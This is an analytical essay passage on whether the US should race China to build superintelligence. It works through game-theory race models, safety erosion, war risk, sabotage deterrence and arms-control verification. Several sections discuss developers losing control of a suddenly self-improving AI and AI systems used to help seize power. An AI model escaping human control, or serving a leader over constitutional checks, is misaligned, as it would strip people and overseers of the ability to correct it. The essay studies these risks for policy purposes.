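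For the last few days of the shutdown, the government let only a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. Anthropic itself had earlier limited Mythos to a chosen group, so companies as well as governments can create exclusive access. Trump also signed an order that month inviting developers to give the government new models up to 30 days before their trusted partners get them. These arrangements fall far short of the exclusive access that could enable a coup, and early testing can make a release safer. Early access would be more dangerous if models were much more powerful and officials used the head start for their own purposes. One safeguard would be to give Congress and the courts AI as good as the executive branch's. An August 2025 agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government was a step towards that.

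### How much risk at home is a longer lead worth?

Forethought asks whether it would be better to live in a world where America is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. The answer depends on four chances:

chance of lasting tyranny = (chance that China leads × chance that its lead brings lasting tyranny) + (chance that America leads × chance that someone seizes lasting control there)

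Suppose, as an illustration, that China has a 20% chance of leading if America doesn't race, and that a Chinese lead has a 50% chance of bringing lasting tyranny. The risk from a Chinese lead is then 10%. If America leads in the other 80% of cases, and an American lead has a 5% chance of ending in a seizure of power, that adds 4 percentage points, for a total risk of 14%.

Suppose that racing cuts China's chance of leading from 20% to 10%, which reduces China's contribution to the total risk to 5 percentage points. Racing would then lower the total only if it kept the risk from an American lead below 10%, which is twice the risk without racing. If a Chinese lead had only a 20% chance of bringing lasting tyranny, that limit would fall to about 7%.

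Nobody knows the true figures, and the calculation leaves out accidents. It also counts every tyranny as equally bad, which some advocates of racing would dispute. But it shows that believing in a grave threat from China is not enough to justify racing however much it damages American institutions.

The risk of concentrating power at home depends on how the US races as well as how fast. A secret national project under the president's direct control would probably raise that risk much more than several companies working under published rules. Independent audits, technical experts for Congress, and a law against AI systems that put a leader's orders above the Constitution would slow research only slightly. People who want to race because they fear tyranny have good reason to demand all three safeguards.

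## If the rivalry is real, is racing the right response?

Suppose that China is a capable rival, that its government would misuse a lead in AI, and that America could race without damaging its own democracy. Going faster could still be the wrong choice for America, because the result depends on how China responds. If both countries speed up, neither may gain much of an advantage over the other, and both will have less time to make their AI safe.

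Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but will settle for a rabbit if the other hunter leaves.

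### Which game is it?

A 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out when each picture applies. In its model, two countries choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes. If one country builds it and keeps control, it gains as much as the other loses. If the builder loses control, both suffer a disaster. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

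Suppose that winning is worth 10 points, losing costs 10 and a disaster costs 90. If the chance of disaster is 5%, a country that builds alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points. The full results are as follows, with America's points first:

| 5% chance of disaster | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| America builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

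This is a prisoner's dilemma. America does better by building whether China holds back (5 instead of 0) or builds (−4.5 instead of −14). China reasons the same way, so both build and both lose 4.5 points.

The picture changes if the chance of disaster is 20%:

| 20% chance of disaster | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| America builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

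The game is now a stag hunt. A country that builds alone expects to lose 10 points, so America would hold back if it trusted China to do the same. If it expected China to build, it would build too, because it would expect to lose 18 points by building and 26 by holding back.

The change from one game to the other comes when the chance of disaster reaches:

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

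With these numbers, the threshold is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. It would rise to 50% if a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and fall to 1% if a disaster were 99 times as bad.

The cost of coming second does not appear in this formula, but it affects how much the two sides must trust each other. A country that holds back alone suffers more if losing is terrible, so it needs to be surer of its rival. The same numbers show how likely China must be to hold back before America should do so too:

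| Chance of disaster | Trust needed if losing costs 10 | Trust needed if losing costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

The post quotes a critic, Hunter Ash, who thinks an agreement could work only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%. He argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back from building one could not retaliate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that his 50% threshold is too high for anyone who thinks a disaster would be much worse than a win would be good. His worry about being defenseless is still a reason to demand more trust.

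The leaders' choices in these tables depend on how dangerous they themselves think superintelligence is. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. A president who put it at 1% would build even if he were certain China would not, unless he thought disaster was at least 99 times as bad as winning was good. Two governments that disagree about the danger could therefore fail to reach an agreement even with perfect inspections.

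The model leaves out the medicines and wealth that superintelligence might bring everyone, and the possibility that a third country will build it. Both omissions make holding back look better than it may be.

### Building carefully or building fast

Governments rarely consider stopping AI altogether. More often they choose between a faster approach and a more careful one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model that choice for RAND. In their model one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets a benefit *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If either country takes the fast approach, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A careful country facing a fast one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

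(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up alone. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country would still win 30% of the time. Speeding up then adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of winning, and winning is worth 80 more than coming second, so the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. A country that cares only about its own payoff will speed up unless the danger lowers that payoff by more than 16. If a careful country would win 45% of the time, the gain falls to 4. It also falls to 4 if the runner-up can copy the winner so well that second place is worth 80.

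So an advocate of speed needs to show that winning is valuable, that speed makes a real difference to who wins, and that the winner would keep most of the benefit.

Abraham and colleagues also model the countries choosing in repeated rounds until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to speed up for good if the other does. That threat can keep both careful while AGI is probably still far off, provided that both do better in the meantime by developing carefully than by racing. It loses its force when AGI may arrive in the next round, because there may be no later round in which to carry it out. This is a reason to negotiate early. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that including risks that build up over time in a race model could also create conditions for cooperation.

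### How a race wears down safety

In these models the chance of disaster is fixed, or depends only on a choice between fast and careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let the competitors decide how many precautions to take. Their model has the following parts:

- There are *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *μ*.
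- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

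The higher *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by taking risks.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

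*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the calculated safety level is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with *μ* = 1 would choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With half as much enmity, they would take full precautions. Five bitter enemies would choose a level of one fifth, which gives an 80% chance of disaster.

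Surprisingly, the teams take more risks when they know more. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two milder rivals (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five bitter enemies (*e* = 1) | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close skimps on safety to stay ahead. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great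 deal, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be a weak team that took risks.

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some safety work makes AI more useful. But the model does identify what a government could change. Without having to win the race, a government could reduce hostility or encourage projects to merge.

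### Do the reasons for racing also make it too dangerous?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose if the two beliefs people must hold to favor it are true. Those beliefs are that superintelligence would let its owner overpower even a nuclear state, and that governments understand this.

One reason not to race is that it could start a war. If China expected an American superintelligence to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong motive to attack the project before it was finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand what was coming, but then America would have no rival to race. America might try to hide the project, but its data centres, electricity use and staff would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for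 anyone to stop and test. China would have less reason to attack if it could steal the results, but then America would gain little by racing.

The other main reason is loss of control. To overpower every other army and every other AI, a system would probably have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave its developers the least time to learn how to control it. (Their third reason is the danger that a successful project would pose to democracy at home.)

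The argument has a gap in the first of the three cases, where America races while China is unaware. America might do this because it expects China to become aware later, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024. A lead built in the meantime could be valuable, although a large and visible American project might alert China. The argument also doesn't apply to people who want America to lead in chip sales or military adoption. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

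They also don't claim that a government should always hold back. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build. But if an agreement with good inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5%, they should hold back.

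*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, lists three dangers of racing: America might lose, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI. The risk of losing is a reason not to race if an American sprint would provoke a Chinese effort that would not otherwise have happened, though a country that holds back can also fall behind.

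Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over seemingly harmless research. James Fearon, who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every measure a state might take to protect its nuclear weapons. Even if he is right, a government might attack because of a mistaken fear. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, or if a crisis began over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

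A race could also make war more likely even if no one builds superintelligence. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, and a state that is falling behind might let a machine decide when to launch its missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a country far enough ahead can pause to make its AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him. When all competitors know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is bitter, at 1, the leader needs a lead of 1 to take full precautions and can take only half of them with a lead of 0.5. If enmity fell to 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would be enough for full precautions, so better relations can partly substitute for a longer lead.

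Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires too much to go right. China would have to let America finish without attacking and then accept American terms, or America would have to disarm it without intolerable harm. American leaders would also have to want to use the lead to improve safety. In September, President Trump said America was ahead and still refused to slow down. Another president might choose differently, but anyone who wants to race now and slow down later should explain who will order the slowdown.

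How the country gets its lead also matters. Better security at the labs can lengthen a lead without anyone skipping a test. A developer that gets ahead by cutting precautions has already given up some of the safety the lead was supposed to provide.

### No finish line, and knowledge that leaks

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would last. The space race had a clear end, but rivals can keep developing military AI indefinitely. In their view, a country could win permanently only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research, or frightening it into permanent submission. If American officials intend any of these, they should tell the public, because most people don't take "winning a race" to mean a war of domination.

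Followers also learn from leaders. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly assigned engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built its other models. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to copying by three Chinese companies. When followers depend on this kind of copying, a leader that moves faster also speeds them up.

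Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI depends partly on such chips. Their evidence that technology leaks is therefore stronger for AI methods than for computing power, and a lasting lead based on hardware remains possible.

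The most serious objection to their view is that AI could improve itself. Suppose America is six months ahead of China when its AI becomes good enough to make AI research four times as fast. By the time China reaches the same point, America will have made what used to be two years' worth of progress. America's lead is still six months, but the gap in capability between the two countries' systems is now much larger.

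Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that progress will run into limits on hardware and electricity, where China has strengths. That may be right, but a small lead becomes dangerous if it grows large enough, for long enough, that the leader can stop everyone else, even if it later stops growing. Amodei was worried enough about AI speeding up research to call for a slower pace. That possibility makes a lead more valuable but also makes an accident more likely, so it can justify racing only if the first effect is larger.

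### Sabotage instead of a race

Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who helped spread the race argument in Washington, have also warned against trying to win outright. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage a country that makes a bid for dominance. A rival could use cyberattacks to corrupt the training of that country's AI or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attacks, and think it already roughly describes the leading powers' position.

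To keep it stable, they want governments to state in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They still want America to compete by making its own chips and adopting military AI.

The threat of sabotage works only if each side can tell when the other is getting close to superintelligence, and if sabotage would stop the project without starting a war. Both conditions are uncertain. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks, and a missile strike on a nuclear power could do far more harm than it prevented. But if sabotage did work, racing would be a poor way to reach superintelligence first, because the leader would become the target.

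A plan from RAND depends less on what China does. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the race, rather than on winning or slowing it. It could, for example, prepare defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Such measures would be useful whether China raced, held back or cheated on an agreement.

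### Would China hold back too?

Many advocates of racing assume that China would take advantage of any American restraint. Nobody has tested this directly, because the American government has never offered to slow down. China's responses to smaller proposals, and to proposals from American companies, provide some evidence.

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He was speaking at an annual conference in Shanghai, so he was not simply reacting to the plan. The proposal would suit a country that wants more access to American technology. The offer shows that Beijing wants to be seen as cooperative, but not that it would accept limits on its own labs.

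Chinese commentators were suspicious of Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. Qi (2026) collected their views in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, for the state-owned Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down and said they all wanted "others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume other countries will do to them what Americans would do to others. A foreign ministry spokesman criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but did not say whether China would slow down.

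Ma's prediction is almost the same as the one American opponents of a slowdown make about China. In a stag hunt, such suspicion is enough to keep both sides racing even if both would rather stop. The commentators had some grounds for their suspicion, because Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls. For a country that is behind, slowing down under those conditions could mean agreeing to stay behind. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of American AI.

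The US and China have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced both on September 25, after Xi Jinping visited Washington. The dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

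The agreement's name makes it sound more ambitious than it is. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an "AI Dialogue". Neither text limits what anyone may build. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit as having produced few breakthroughs. It also noted that Xi wanted AI to develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

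This record is evidence against the claim that China will never cooperate. It shows little about whether China would accept a limit that required a real sacrifice, since the steps so far have required almost none. If a Chinese lab lost control of an AI agent and Beijing promptly told Washington through the incident channel, that would be better evidence, because Beijing would be giving up some secrecy and pride for safety.

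Some restraint makes sense even if the other side doesn't reciprocate. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so the United States has a reason to share what it learns about safety even if China shares nothing. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI obey its developer may also make it a better weapon.

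### Does talk of a race create one?

Two countries can end up in an arms race even if both want only to be safe. When one builds up its defenses, the other can't rule out an attack, so it builds up too. Scholars call this a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk creates one in AI, because each country takes the other's investment as proof that the competition is real and urgent.

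Werner described such a cycle in 2024. After America restricted chip exports, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Some American officials could then treat the fund as a reason for more restrictions.

But this was the third such Chinese fund in ten years, and the first two came before the 2022 export controls. China already wanted its own chip industry, so the controls could at most have made the effort larger or more urgent. The controls are also actions, which affect a rival more than speeches do. And after years of American race talk, Beijing still doesn't appear to be rushing towards superintelligence, which would be surprising if talk alone were enough to start a race.

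The narrower claim that race talk makes cooperation harder has better support. One safety proposal's American author presented it as a way to keep the US lead. That may have helped him in Washington, but it was part of the reason Chinese commentators dismissed the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

### What verification would need

An agreement to hold back would need some way to detect cheating, but according to Katzke and Futerman, detection would not have to be perfect. The greater the danger both sides see in a race, the less confident each needs to be that the other is holding back. In the earlier example, leaders who saw a 50% chance of disaster needed to be only 11% to 20% confident of this.

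Past arms control agreements have had mixed results. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, America and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each side checked the other's work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to know that a country is keeping its word, but what they see may also help its enemy. This conflict is worst for technologies that look the same in civilian and military use and are used throughout a country, so it is very severe for AI in general.

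Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to monitor, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. The second point is sound, but the first is doubtful now that companies use enormous data centres for ordinary commercial models. An inspector who found one would still have to learn what it was doing. A working system would probably have to include:

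- a list of large data centres, which each side could check against satellite images and electricity use
- records of where advanced chips are, so that neither side could assemble a secret stockpile
- a way to tell training from everyday use, such as inspectors on site or chips that securely record their own work
- protection for employees who report a secret project
- checks frequent enough to catch a violation before it pays off, since a yearly visit would not stop a project that needed only six months

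Satellites would provide only part of this. Photographs of Huawei's Horinger site gave Epoch AI only a rough estimate of its computing power and could not show what the chips were computing. The task will become harder if developers learn to spread training across many small sites, or to build superintelligence with far fewer chips.

Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information suggests that inspectors should also check whether a country is keeping to its limits without revealing how capable its best AI is. A country that learned its rival was just behind might start cutting corners. Keeping capabilities secret would make inspections easier for the United States to accept, because China would want to check American data centres too, and some of those hold the model weights that American officials most want to keep from China.
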